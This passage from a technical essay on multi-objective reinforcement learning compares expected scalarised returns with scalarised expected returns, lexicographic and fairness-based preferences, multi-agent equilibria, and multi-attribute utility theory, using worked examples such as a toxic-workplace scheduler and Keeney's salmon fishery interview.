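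They then add the axiom that past events do not change how the agent ranks future ones, and obtain Markov decision processes with vector rewards compared lexicographically. In one of their examples, an agent has four steps on a small map where some moves carry a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one starting point, the agent passes up a high reward because the route to it is riskier. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it goes for the higher reward.

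Shakerinava and colleagues prove that even without continuity, given finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, a single stationary, deterministic policy is best from every starting state, as with an ordinary scalar reward. This is not true of constrained Markov decision processes, where the agent maximises one expected return while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a robot's collision risk may be at most 1%, and it can take either a fast route with a 2% risk that takes 10 minutes or a slow route with no risk that takes 20. Its best policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin, which gives a 1% risk and an average time of 15 minutes.

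That constrained robot violates independence. It prefers an equal mixture of the fast and slow routes to the slow route alone, so independence requires it to prefer the fast route to the slow one. It doesn't, because the fast route exceeds the limit. A lexicographic robot would take the slow route. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the familiar properties of optimal policies do not depend on continuity.

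They also acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. In the robot example, if every route has a slightly different collision risk, no routes tie and speed never affects the choice. The robot would accept a detour of several hours to reduce the risk from 0.00100% to 0.00099%. If staying in the depot is safer than any route, it never makes a delivery.

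In a known environment, an ordinary utility function can often produce the same behaviour. Suppose the collision risks of any two routes are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, and their average times differ by at most 8 minutes. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes per collision, any difference in risk counts for at least 10 minutes, so the robot always chooses the safer route. But if a new road opens that saves 5 minutes and adds 0.001 to the risk, the added risk counts for only 1 minute, so the robot takes the road, which a lexicographic robot would not do.

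### Agreeing only on the best policies

An agent needs only a best policy, so it may not matter if its utility function ranks the other policies incorrectly. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function *representative* if it agrees with the agent's preferences on every pair of return distributions, and *quasi-representative* at a state if the policies that maximise it from that state are exactly the ones the agent ranks highest. The second requirement applies to one particular MOMDP and does not constrain how the function ranks inferior policies against each other.

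His example is a single decision among three actions, which pay (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with the first objective taking absolute priority. The function u(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y ranks the three actions correctly but misranks some randomised policies. Taking the third action with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.05 gives an average of (0.95, 1). The lexicographic order places this below (1, 0), but u ranks it higher, at 0.955 against 0.9. With a larger weight on the first objective, the same error occurs when the second action has a smaller probability. (Rodriguez-Soto instead compares (1, 0) with mixtures of the first two actions, but a weight of 0.9 ranks those correctly.) The function u(x, y) = 10x + y is still quasi-representative here, because it has the same single best policy as the lexicographic order, which is always to take the third action.

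According to Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 12, a quasi-representative utility function exists at every state of any finite MOMDP if the preference relation is complete and transitive and, at each state, some policy is at least as good as all the others. The theorem has one version for ESR, where the agent ranks return distributions, and one for SER, where it ranks average return vectors. Neither version assumes independence or continuity.

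The ESR version is false as stated, and a single decision is enough to show it. Let one action pay (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), after which the run ends. A policy is a probability p of taking the first action. Let the agent like a fair coin toss best, and let it like other policies less the further p is from 1/2. This preference is complete and transitive, and p = 1/2 is its one best policy, so all the theorem's conditions hold. But under ESR, policy p scores

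E[u(G)] = p · u(1, 0) + (1 − p) · u(0, 1),

which is a straight line in p. If u(1, 0) is larger, only p = 1 is optimal, and if u(0, 1) is larger, only p = 0 is. If they are equal, every policy is optimal. A fair toss is never the only optimum, so no quasi-representative utility function exists. Rodriguez-Soto uses the same environment in an earlier example and writes down the same kind of average for its ESR scores.

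The proof goes wrong where it assigns values to E[u(G)]. It gives a positive number to the best return distribution at each state and sets E[u(G)] = 0 for all the others, as if each distribution's score could be chosen independently. But u is defined on returns, and its values there determine the expected utility of every distribution. In the coin example, the proof assigns 0 to p = 1 and to p = 0, so u(1, 0) = 0 and u(0, 1) = 0. The fair toss must then also have expected utility 0, but the proof assigns it 1. The function the proof constructs scores whole distributions, so it is not a utility function under ESR.

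Under ESR, the score of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their scores, so the coin toss can be optimal only if both policies are. If a preference ranks such a mixture highest but does not rank both policies highest, no utility function under ESR can have the same set of best policies.

This objection doesn't apply to the SER version, where u scores the average return, (p, 1 − p), because each p gives a different vector. A designer can set u(½, ½) = 1 and give every other vector 0, as the proof does, which makes the fair toss the only optimum. This function is of little use to a learning agent, because all other policies score the same and the agent can't tell which way to improve. The smaller of the two averages, min(x, y), has the same optimum and rises steadily towards it.

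Rodriguez-Soto counts lexicographic orders among the preferences that the theorem covers, and for orders over average returns this conclusion also holds under ESR. In a finite MOMDP with discounting, the average returns available from a state form a polytope, and the lexicographic best is one of its corners. If the first objective has a large enough weight and the others have smaller weights in order of priority, the weighted sum is highest only at that corner. The average of a weighted sum is the same under ESR and SER, so the failed step in the proof does not affect this case.

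### One treat and two children

Many people prefer a coin toss in some situations. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children who both want it. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. If the return lists the treats each child receives, her options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and an equal mixture of the two. By independence, if she is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them should be no better to her than either one.

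The economist Peter Diamond had made a similar point in 1967 against John Harsanyi, whose axioms lead a society to maximise a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, presents it with one kidney and two patients, each with utility 1 if they receive it and 0 if they don't. Giving it to either patient yields a sum of 1. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 1/2, which also sums to 1, so the toss is no better on Harsanyi's account. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the example and shows that even very weak notions of fairness in people's chances conflict with the independence axiom.

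A utility function under ESR can reward fair results, for instance by using the smaller of the two children's totals as the utility. That doesn't help when every possible result is equally lopsided. The mother wants to equalise the children's chances, which depend on the whole distribution rather than on any one return.

A common reply, which John Broome among others has defended, is that the description of the outcomes is incomplete. A child who loses a fair toss had a chance of getting the treat, unlike a child the mother passes over. If this difference matters to her, it belongs in the outcome. We can add a third objective, f, that is 1 if the procedure was fair and 0 otherwise, and let u(x, y, f) = x + y + ½f. Giving the treat to a child without a toss yields (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), each with utility 1. A toss yields (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1), each with utility 1.5, so the mother maximises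 expected utility by tossing the coin. She does not violate independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outcomes she could have chosen directly.

The richer description also explains why the mother tosses only once. Suppose the coin favours her daughter. Under the original description, the mother faces the same options as before, and since she prefers a toss to handing over the treat, she ought to keep tossing. The richer description includes the fact that a fair toss has already taken place, so giving the treat to her daughter completes the fair procedure. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that debates about such inconsistency over time have mostly concerned attitudes to risk and ambiguity, although similar considerations apply to fairness.

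For the reply to work for a reinforcement learning agent, the designer has to make the coin part of the environment, with an action for tossing it and a state that records the result. Otherwise, an agent that hands over the treat at random earns the same reward as one that always favours the same child, because the reward in a MOMDP depends on the states and the agent's action, not on the probability with which its policy chose that action.

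Redescribing outcomes in this way creates two problems. First, if any feature of a procedure can count as part of the outcome, a defender can explain away every apparent violation of independence by adding another feature, and the axiom no longer rules anything out. The defender therefore needs a separate reason to include fairness in the outcome but not, for example, a liking for gambles with round-numbered odds. Second, the theorem requires preferences over every lottery on the new outcomes, including one that gives the daughter the treat with certainty as the result of a fair toss. No toss can produce that lottery, and it is unclear what the mother would be comparing if asked to rank it.

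## Should the agent score each outcome or the average outcome?

The standard advice is that the agent should maximise ESR if a single run determines how well off the user is, and SER if the user lives with the average of many runs. Rodriguez-Soto gives this advice with the two usual examples. A patient chooses a treatment once and cannot average its consequences over other attempts, so ESR applies. A commuter whose navigation system picks a route every day cares about the average travel time over months or years, so SER applies. Mertens and colleagues add the example of a company whose servers process large numbers of videos each day, which cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay.

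The commuter is a less clear case than the patient. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) uses commuting as an example for ESR. If the journey is quick and comfortable on some days and long and miserable on others, the commuter's average utility will probably differ from the utility of the average journey. Hayes and colleagues say the choice depends on the employer. SER fits if the employer is flexible, because early days compensate for late ones, but ESR fits if the employer fines every late arrival. The commuter travels equally often in both cases, so the choice depends on whether good journeys make up for bad ones, not just on whether the journey is repeated.

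Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, draws the same contrast for a power plant that follows one policy every day. He recommends SER if the government limits annual CO₂ emissions and ESR if it limits daily emissions. But a regulator enforcing an annual limit checks what the plant actually emitted that year, not its expected emissions. A policy whose expected annual emissions equal the limit passes under SER, yet if emissions vary symmetrically around that average, the plant exceeds the limit in about half of all years. The operator should therefore score each possible year, which is ESR with a year as the run.

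### Why most algorithms maximise SER

Mertens and colleagues trace SER to White's 1982 paper and to a 2013 survey by Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and Dazeley. The survey also listed the lack of methods for ESR as an open problem. Five years later, Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé presented what they believed was the first algorithm for learning under ESR with a nonlinear utility function.

They suggest that the delay arose partly because most researchers had adopted the assumption from multi-objective optimisation that the solution to a problem is its Pareto front, the set of policies whose average return vectors no other policy dominates. Anyone who starts there has already averaged the returns and has no reason to ask how people will use the policy. The failure of the Bellman equation under ESR, described earlier, was also a technical obstacle.

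Game theorists usually did the opposite. According to *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020), they applied the utility function directly to the payoffs of each play, which is ESR. Most of them used weighted sums, though, so for them the two criteria were equivalent. Neither field seems to have adopted its criterion because someone had argued for it.

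### Fish without a fire

SER usually violates the independence axiom when u is nonlinear, so it is not an expected-utility rule for someone who will live through only one run. In an example from Roijers and colleagues where this matters, a cook has limited time before a feast to catch fish at a river and gather wood in a forest. Each attempt to catch a fish succeeds with probability 0.1, and each attempt to gather wood with probability 0.9. Cooking one fish takes two units of wood, so the utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the units of wood, rounded down.

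Suppose the cook has 40 steps, and walking from the river to the forest takes one of them. A policy that tosses a coin and then spends the whole afternoon either fishing or gathering wood collects on average 2 fish and about 17.5 units of wood. Its SER is 2, but its ESR is 0 because the cook never has both fish and wood on the same evening. The SER of 2 would be meaningful only if the cook could save leftover fish and wood to combine with those from other afternoons.

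### How many runs make an average?

That suggests a way to get from one criterion to the other. Let the outcome be the average of N independent runs of the same policy, and score that:

E[u((G₁ + … + G_N) / N)].

For N = 1, this score is ESR. As N grows, the average approaches E[G], and the score approaches SER if the returns are bounded and u is continuous at E[G]. So SER is the expected utility of someone who receives the average return of very many runs.

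Policy A from the earlier comparison gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and policy B always gives (4, 4). The table shows both policies' scores when utility is the smaller of the two totals and when it is their product.

| Runs averaged | A, smaller total | B, smaller total | A, product | B, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 3.125 | 4 | 18.75 | 16 |
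| 16 | 4.02 | 4 | 23.44 | 16 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 4 | 24.75 | 16 |
| limit | 5 | 4 | 25 | 16 |

With two runs, A gives one of each vector half the time, for an average of (5, 5) and a score of 5. Otherwise it gives the same vector twice and scores 0, so its expected score is 2.5. If utility is the smaller total, A first overtakes B at 16 runs (at 15 it scores 3.95). If utility is the product, A scores 25(1 − 1/N) over N runs and overtakes B at three. A designer who expects "many" runs therefore needs to know how many there will be and which u applies.

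The two columns for A also approach their limits at different speeds. With the smaller total, A falls short of 5 by roughly 4/√N, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many runs. With the product, the shortfall is 25/N. The smaller total converges more slowly because it has a kink at (5, 5), where A's averages cluster. If u jumps at the average, as with the plant whose expected emissions equal the legal limit, the score may never get close to SER.

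More general results support this. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) studies agents whose objective depends on how often they visit each state. This fits the present framework if each state is treated as an objective with a reward of 1 per visit. The paper proves that an agent which optimises for infinitely many runs, but gets only n, loses at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, provided the objective doesn't change too steeply. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) proves a lower bound on the gap between a policy's score for n runs and its score for infinitely many. If the objective curves by at least some minimum amount everywhere, this gap is at least proportional to the variance of the policy's state visits divided by n.

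Mutti and colleagues also tested the extreme case of a single run in three small environments. In one, the agent has six steps to visit the states as evenly as possible. The best policy for a single run chooses actions based on the states already visited, and it spreads its visits evenly every time. The best policy for infinitely many runs chooses at random in each state, so its visits are even on average but lopsided in some runs.

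Santos and colleagues show that scoring each run and scoring the average run can give different results even when runs never end, although Mutti and colleagues had suggested that the difference fades in that case. In their example, an agent moves at its first step into one of two states and stays there forever. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected visits are split evenly between the two states, but each run stays in only one of them. Discounting has a similar effect even when the agent can't get stuck, because the first few steps get most of the weight. A single very long run does match the average over many runs if the agent follows a stationary policy, cannot get stuck in one part of the environment, and counts late rewards as much as early ones.

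### Who receives the average?

The calculation for A assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a hidden condition favours one of the two objectives, with equal probability, and the favoured objective gets the 10 in 90% of runs. A's expected return is still (5, 5) and its SER is still 5. But after many runs its actual average will be close to (9, 1) or (1, 9), which scores 1, well below B's 4. An error in the agent's model of the environment can also move the actual average away from the expected one, since it affects every run in the same direction.

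The calculation also assumes that one person experiences all N runs. A hospital that treats thousands of people repeats its policy more often than any commuter, but each patient gets one treatment. In the earlier treatment example from Röpke and colleagues, with the product as utility, plan A gives full efficacy or full comfort but never both, so it scores 0 for every patient, while plan B scores 0.2025. If the hospital instead averages the outcomes of N patients before applying the same function, plan A scores 0.25(1 − 1/N), which exceeds plan B's 0.2025 when N is at least six. The hospital would then choose plan A, even though every patient would be better off under plan B by their own utility function.

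Averaging also requires that nothing along the way prevents the later runs. Suppose the commuter's flexible employer doesn't mind the odd late arrival but dismisses anyone who is late three days in a row. A route with an even chance of being late each day may look fine on average, but it gives the commuter a 70% chance of losing the job within 16 working days. The commuter will therefore probably not complete the year of commuting that a yearly average assumes.

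Even when all these conditions hold, repeating a randomised policy may be a poor way to use the runs. Suppose the agent chooses between (10, 0) and (0, 10) in each of two runs, and its utility is the smaller of the two objectives' averages over those runs. Tossing a coin before each run gives an expected utility of 2.5, while choosing each option once guarantees 5. In the example from *AETDICE*, a coin toss between two lopsided actions beats a compromise under SER, but over two runs the agent does better still by using each action once, which reaches the full log 25.

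All this favours treating the whole sequence as one long run and maximising ESR over it. The agent can then respond to earlier results, and the model can include dismissal, bankruptcy or a shared hidden cause. However, the problem becomes larger, and the agent has more to remember and fewer complete runs to learn from. SER is a reasonable shortcut when there are many nearly independent runs and one party receives all the outcomes. The video company nearly meets these conditions, at least if no customer minds waiting for a particular video.

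### One workplace, several timescales

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can call for several criteria at once. Toxicologists distinguish acute exposure (within 24 hours), sub-acute exposure (up to 28 days) and chronic exposure (much longer periods), which Mertens and colleagues match to RSR, ESR and SER respectively. An employer who wants to protect staff has to monitor all three. Sub-chronic exposure, which lasts up to 90 days, would fall between ESR and SER, and for this Mertens and colleagues suggest summing the doses from three monthly runs. This is the calculation above with N = 3, except that it adds the runs instead of averaging them.

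Their experiment is the one described earlier, in which an agent assigns three workers to three toxic jobs for 30 days. For a worker with a monthly dose D, the utility is

1 / (1 + e^(0.02(D − 400))),

and the agent's utility is the sum over the three workers. Each term is close to 1 for low doses, 0.5 at 400 and close to 0 for high ones. The daily version has the same shape.

They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion. For ESR they used the policy-gradient method of Roijers and colleagues, which adjusts the policy according to the utility of complete runs. For SER they modified proximal policy optimisation to apply u to the predicted average return. For RSR they trained a deep Q-network, which predicts the future reward of each action, on the daily utilities. They also trained a fourth agent on all three criteria, scoring it by the product of the average daily utility, the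 ESR and the SER. An evolution strategy searched for good policies for this agent by trying random variations. They plotted the doses from 50 runs of the resulting policies.

The agent with the combined score gave the least skilled worker the most toxic job even more often than the SER agent did. Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that the workplace is unsafe and needs more staff or better protection. An employer who looked only at the ESR or RSR result might miss that problem.

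A short calculation supports them about the workplace but casts doubt on the comparison between the criteria. Leaving out the noise, a worker's dose divided by (1 − skill) equals the toxicity of the job. The three jobs have a combined toxicity of 105 a day, so over 30 days every possible schedule satisfies

D₁/0.25 + D₂/0.4 + D₃/0.8 = 3,150.

If all three doses are equal, each is about 406. No schedule can therefore keep everyone below 400. Three schedules compare as follows:

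| Schedule | Monthly doses | Monthly utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the job that suits their skill | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 |
| Rotation that equalises the doses | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 |
| Least skilled worker always on the worst job | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 |

Without noise every month is the same, so these scores hold for both ESR and SER, and rotation comes last under both. Noise changes the scores somewhat, but rotation still comes last. The ESR agent learned rotation anyway, so its learning algorithm probably stopped short of the optimum. Rotation looks the fairest of the three, but the utility function gives a higher score to sacrificing one worker, because once someone's dose is far above 400, their term is already close to 0 and further exposure barely lowers the score.

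The combined score has a similar problem. Mertens and colleagues describe the sacrificing policies as optimal for it, but keeping everyone on their own job scores about 11, while always giving the least skilled worker the worst job scores about 8. The different schedules are therefore better evidence about the four algorithms and the shape of u than about when to choose SER or ESR.

The argument about timescales does not depend on the experiment. Mertens and colleagues also mention companies that want a low average order time to keep costs down, but also want to avoid the few very long waits that lead to bad reviews. In some cases ESR can already combine the timescales. A designer can add an objective that accumulates each day's harm, then apply u to its monthly total together with the monthly doses. Effects that build up over several months need longer runs.

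### When other agents respond

The choice of criterion has a further effect when several agents interact. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Rădulescu and colleagues study a game in which two players each choose left, middle or right and both receive the same vector:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Left | Middle | Right |
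|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Player 1's utility is x₁² + x₂², which is higher for lopsided vectors. Player 2's is x₁ · x₂, which is higher for balanced ones.

Under ESR, each vector can be replaced by the two players' utilities for it, which turns the game into an ordinary one. John Nash proved that every such finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In one equilibrium of this game, player 2 always chooses middle while player 1 tosses a coin between left and right. Every play then gives (3, 1) or (1, 3). Either is worth 10 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

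Under SER the same strategies are unstable. Their average is (2, 2), which is worth 8 to player 1. By always choosing left, player 1 can get an average of (3, 1), which is worth 10. Player 2 would then switch to right, which brings the average back to (2, 2). Whatever player 1 does, player 2 has a reply that restores (2, 2), and player 1 can always move away from it. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium under SER. The cause is player 1's convex utility function. If both players' utility functions were continuous and concave, an equilibrium would exist under SER as well, by a standard extension of Nash's theorem.

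Rădulescu and colleagues find that a correlated equilibrium may exist where a Nash equilibrium does not. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside source recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by departing from the recommendation. In their example, the source always recommends middle to player 2, and recommends left to player 1 with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. Player 2's average payoff is (2.5, 1.5), worth 3.75, and no other single action is worth more. Player 2 could reach an average of (2, 2), worth 4, by tossing a coin between middle and right, but their definition lets a player replace the recommended action only with another fixed action.

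The same kind of deviation rules out two of the three Nash equilibria they list under SER for another of their games. In one of the two, the outcome is (4, 1), which is worth 4 to player 2, whose other actions would give (1, 2) or (2, 1), worth 2 each. But if player 2 switches to the action that gives (1, 2) one time in six, the average outcome becomes (3.5, 1.17), worth about 4.08. A similar mixture rules out the second, and only the third is an equilibrium. Checking each single action is enough to confirm an equilibrium under ESR but not under SER, because under SER a mixture can be worth more than any action in it.

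Researchers who study repeated games still have a reason to consider SER. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024), for instance, uses it to model agents that want to do well over repeated interactions. But players who learn adjust to one another between plays, so the plays are not independent runs of fixed policies. An agent that expects the others to react has to plan for the whole series, including how its behaviour in one play changes the others' behaviour in the next.

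## What does the utility function say about risk and about how objectives combine?

Suppose policy P gives (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal chance, and policy Q, like the earlier policy A, gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance. Both have an average return of (5, 5), and on each objective both give 10 half the time and 0 half the time. They differ only in that P gives 10 on both objectives or on neither in a given run, while Q gives 10 on exactly one.

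| Utility function | P | Q | Choice under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | 5 | 0 | P |
| (x₁ + x₂)² | 200 | 100 | P |
| x₁ + x₂ | 10 | 10 | tie |
| √x₁ + √x₂ | 3.16 | 3.16 | tie |
| √(x₁ + x₂) | 2.24 | 3.16 | Q |

SER rates P and Q equally for every u, as it did *careful* and *contrary*. Separate histograms for each objective would not distinguish P from Q either. Under ESR the choice depends on u, but P and Q still tie whenever u is the sum of a function of one objective and a function of the other.

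### Trade-offs and chance

Three of the functions in the table depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂ and increase with it, so they rank all sure returns identically. For example, (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) are equally good under each of them. However, the three functions lead to three different choices between P and Q.

This is possible because u both groups sure returns that the agent finds equally good, into what economists call indifference curves, and sets how far apart in utility those curves are. The curves determine how much of one objective the agent would give up for another, and the distances between them determine which gambles it accepts. For an agent that cares only about the sum, Q involves no risk that matters, because it always ends on the curve where the sum is 10. P ends on the curve for 20 or the one for 0. As with a single objective, this spread is a reason to avoid P if utility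 is the square root of the sum, and a reason to choose P if utility is the square.

Choices between sure outcomes therefore constrain the attitude to risk but do not fully determine it. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, compares an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with a sure (½, ½), where the numbers are payoffs to two groups. A planner who trades the groups' payoffs one for one finds all three vectors equally good, but may still dislike the gamble because one group ends up with everything. Whitmeyer's theorem allows, for example, a rule that values each group's risk separately, by −log E[e⁻ˣ], where x is the group's payoff, and then averages the two values. This rule gives the gamble 0.38 and the sure payoff 0.5.

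Maximum expected utility rules out this preference, as it ruled out the mother's coin toss when the return included only the treats. A planner who maximises expected utility and dislikes the gamble must also prefer a sure (½, ½) to at least one of the sure lopsided outcomes.

### Complements and substitutes

The choice between P and Q depends on the sign of

[u(10, 10) − u(0, 10)] − [u(10, 0) − u(0, 0)].

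The first bracket is the value of raising objective 1 from 0 to 10 when objective 2 is high, and the second is the value of the same improvement when objective 2 is low. If the difference is positive, the objectives are complements, as fish and firewood were for the cook who needed both. Improving one is worth more when the other is high, so the agent wants its successes to occur together and chooses P. If the difference is negative, the objectives are substitutes, and the agent chooses Q so that success on one can make up for failure on the other.

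For a smooth u, the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ gives the same information, because it measures how the value of a little more of one objective changes as the other grows. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, call a person correlation averse if they prefer a coin toss between losing some wealth and losing some health to a coin toss between losing both and losing neither, whatever the starting point and the size of the losses. They prove that an expected-utility maximiser has this preference exactly when the cross-derivative is nowhere positive.

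They do not claim that people ought to be correlation averse. Money may be worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it, which makes wealth and health complements, or worth more because it buys care, which makes them substitutes. They cite evidence for both. Viscusi and Evans estimated a positive cross-derivative from workplace injuries in general, but an almost always negative one from minor injuries alone. The sign can also change within a single utility function. For u = xy − ½x²y², with x and y between 0 and 1, the cross-derivative is 1 − 2xy, so the objectives are complements when xy is below ½ and substitutes when it is above ½.

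"Complements" and "substitutes" here describe attitudes to gambles, which may not match their everyday meaning. An agent with u = (x₁ + x₂)² would swap a unit of one objective for a unit of the other at any time, but the objectives count as complements because the cross-derivative is 2, which is positive.

The term "risk averse" has two definitions when there are several objectives. One, which *Unraveling the Trade-off between Sustainability and Returns* (2023) takes from Kihlstrom and Mirman, requires u to be concave. By Jensen's inequality, an agent with a concave u never prefers a gamble to its average. The other requires every second derivative, including the cross-derivatives, to be zero or negative. The definitions coincide for one objective, but *Multivariate utility maximization with proportional transaction costs* (2008) points out that they differ for more than one, and that Cobb–Douglas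 functions, which multiply powers of the objectives, fail the second. For example, √(x₁x₂) is concave, but it gives P an expected utility of 5 and Q an expected utility of 0. It also gives a sure (5, 5) a utility of 5, so an agent who is risk averse by the first definition can be indifferent between P's all-or-nothing gamble and its average.

Even an agent that dislikes risk on each objective may want to add some. Let u = √(x₁ + x₂), and let objective 2 pay 10 or 0 on the toss of a coin. The agent can choose what happens on objective 1:

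| Objective 1 pays | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 3.05 |
| 10 when objective 2 pays 0, and 0 otherwise | 3.16 |
| 10 when objective 2 pays 10, and 0 otherwise | 2.24 |

The middle row is a hedge, and it beats the sure 5. According to *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026), an agent whose u is concave in objective 1 and has no positive cross-derivative will avoid the added risk if each objective has two possible values, or if the two are jointly normal, provided their correlation is not negative. A designer therefore cannot tell from each objective's curve alone whether an agent will be cautious.

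### Building u from one-objective functions

Scoring every possible return vector directly becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. With ten levels per objective, two objectives give 100 vectors and six give a million. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1993), is concerned with conditions under which u is a simple combination of one-objective functions. These conditions are also called "independence", but they concern the relationship between objectives. A person can satisfy the independence axiom and violate all of them.

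The strongest is additive independence. It holds if the agent is indifferent between P and Q, and between every other pair of gambles built the same way from other levels. Set u(0, 0) = 0 and compare an even chance of (x₁, x₂) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (x₁, 0) or (0, x₂). Indifference means that the expected utilities are equal, and doubling both sides gives

u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, 0) + u(0, x₂).

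So u is a sum of separate functions, each of which may be curved.

Utility independence is weaker. Objective 1 is utility independent of objective 2 if the agent's preferences between gambles on objective 1, with objective 2 held fixed, are the same at every level of objective 2. If this also holds with the objectives reversed, they are mutually utility independent. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, derived what follows from this. Because a utility function for gambles is unique apart from its scale and starting point, u at any fixed x₂ must be a rescaled and shifted version of u at x₂ = 0:

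u(x₁, x₂) = a(x₂) · u(x₁, 0) + u(0, x₂).

The same reasoning for objective 2 gives

u(x₁, x₂) = b(x₁) · u(0, x₂) + u(x₁, 0).

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging,

(a(x₂) − 1) / u(0, x₂) = (b(x₁) − 1) / u(x₁, 0).

The left side depends only on x₂ and the right side only on x₁, so both must equal a constant, k. Solving for a(x₂) and putting it back into the first equation gives

u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, 0) + u(0, x₂) + k · u(x₁, 0) · u(0, x₂).

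Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, write this with functions u₁ and u₂ that each run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂·u₁u₂.

Here k₁ is the utility of having objective 1 at its best and objective 2 at its worst, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. Having both at their best has utility 1, so k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). The form is additive if k is 0. Otherwise it is called multiplicative, because 1 + ku is the product of 1 + kk₁u₁ and 1 + kk₂u₂.

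A preference between two gambles, P and Q, reveals the sign of k, the interaction constant in a two-objective multiplicative utility function. P gives an even chance of the best level (10) on both objectives or the worst (0) on both. Q gives an even chance of 10 on the first and 0 on the second, or the reverse. P's expected utility is ½ and Q's is (k₁ + k₂)/2, where k₁ and k₂ are the objectives' scaling constants. If k₁ = k₂ = 0.3, k is about 4.4, the objectives are complements and P is preferred. If k₁ = k₂ = 0.7, k is about −0.82, the objectives are substitutes and Q is preferred. According to *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, the multiplicative form with negative k represents strict aversion to gambles like P, while the additive form and the multiplicative form with positive k do not.

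Many useful functions fall outside this family. Suppose the choice is between a sure 4 on objective 1 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If u is the smaller of the two objectives' totals and objective 2 is fixed at 10, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If objective 2 is fixed at 2, the sure 4 is better, 2 against 1. With √(x₁ + x₂), the sure 4 is better when objective 2 is 0, but the gamble is slightly better when objective 2 is 100. Neither function satisfies utility independence, because the preferred option on objective 1 depends on the level of objective 2. Abdellaoui and Gonzales advise testing for utility independence by asking what sure amount of objective 1 is worth as much as a given gamble, at three evenly spaced levels of objective 2. If the answers differ by more than a reasonable error, the multiplicative form does not fit.

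*Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that if u is unbounded both above and below, either the additive form holds or some preferences reverse. In the multiplicative form, 1 + ku is the product of two factors. If both stay positive, so does 1 + ku, and u can never cross −1/k. For u to cross that value, one factor must turn negative, and the agent then prefers less of the other objective. A designer who uses this form for long runs should therefore check its behaviour at extreme returns.

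For more objectives, 1 + ku is the product of all the factors 1 + kkᵢuᵢ. The method in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* needs only as many assumptions as there are objectives, and each concerns either a trade-off between two objectives or gambles on one. But a single k applies to all pairs, so fish and wood cannot be complements for a cook if fish and meat are substitutes. If we assume only that each objective by itself is utility independent of the rest, the form allows different interactions for different pairs, but it has more constants to estimate.

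### An interview about salmon

Keeney (1976), in *A Utility Function for Examining Policy Affecting Salmon in the Skeena River*, worked out utility functions for several groups with an interest in a Canadian river. The function for the net fishermen covered annual income from $0 to $25,000, annual days of fishing from 100 (worst) to 0 (best), and the number of salmon species from 1 to 10. Ray Hilborn, who was working on a model of the river's salmon, answered Keeney's questions as he expected the fishermen would.

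The first questions were standard gambles, which compare a sure outcome with a lottery. Hilborn judged an even chance of $0 or $25,000 to be worth a sure $8,000, so u₁(8,000) = ½. Keeney drew an exponential curve through this point and the two endpoints, which puts u₁(7,000) at about 0.45 and u₁(3,000) at about 0.22. As a check on the curve, Hilborn also valued an even chance of $0 or $8,000, and his answer was $3,000. The curve implies about $3,500, which Keeney considered consistent with that answer.

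Next came trade-off questions, which involve no chance. Hilborn was indifferent between no income with no days of work and $7,000 with 100 days of work. He was also indifferent between no income with ten species and $3,000 with one species. With everything else held fixed, these answers mean that

k₂ = k₁ · u₁(7,000) ≈ 0.45k₁ and k₃ = k₁ · u₁(3,000) ≈ 0.22k₁.

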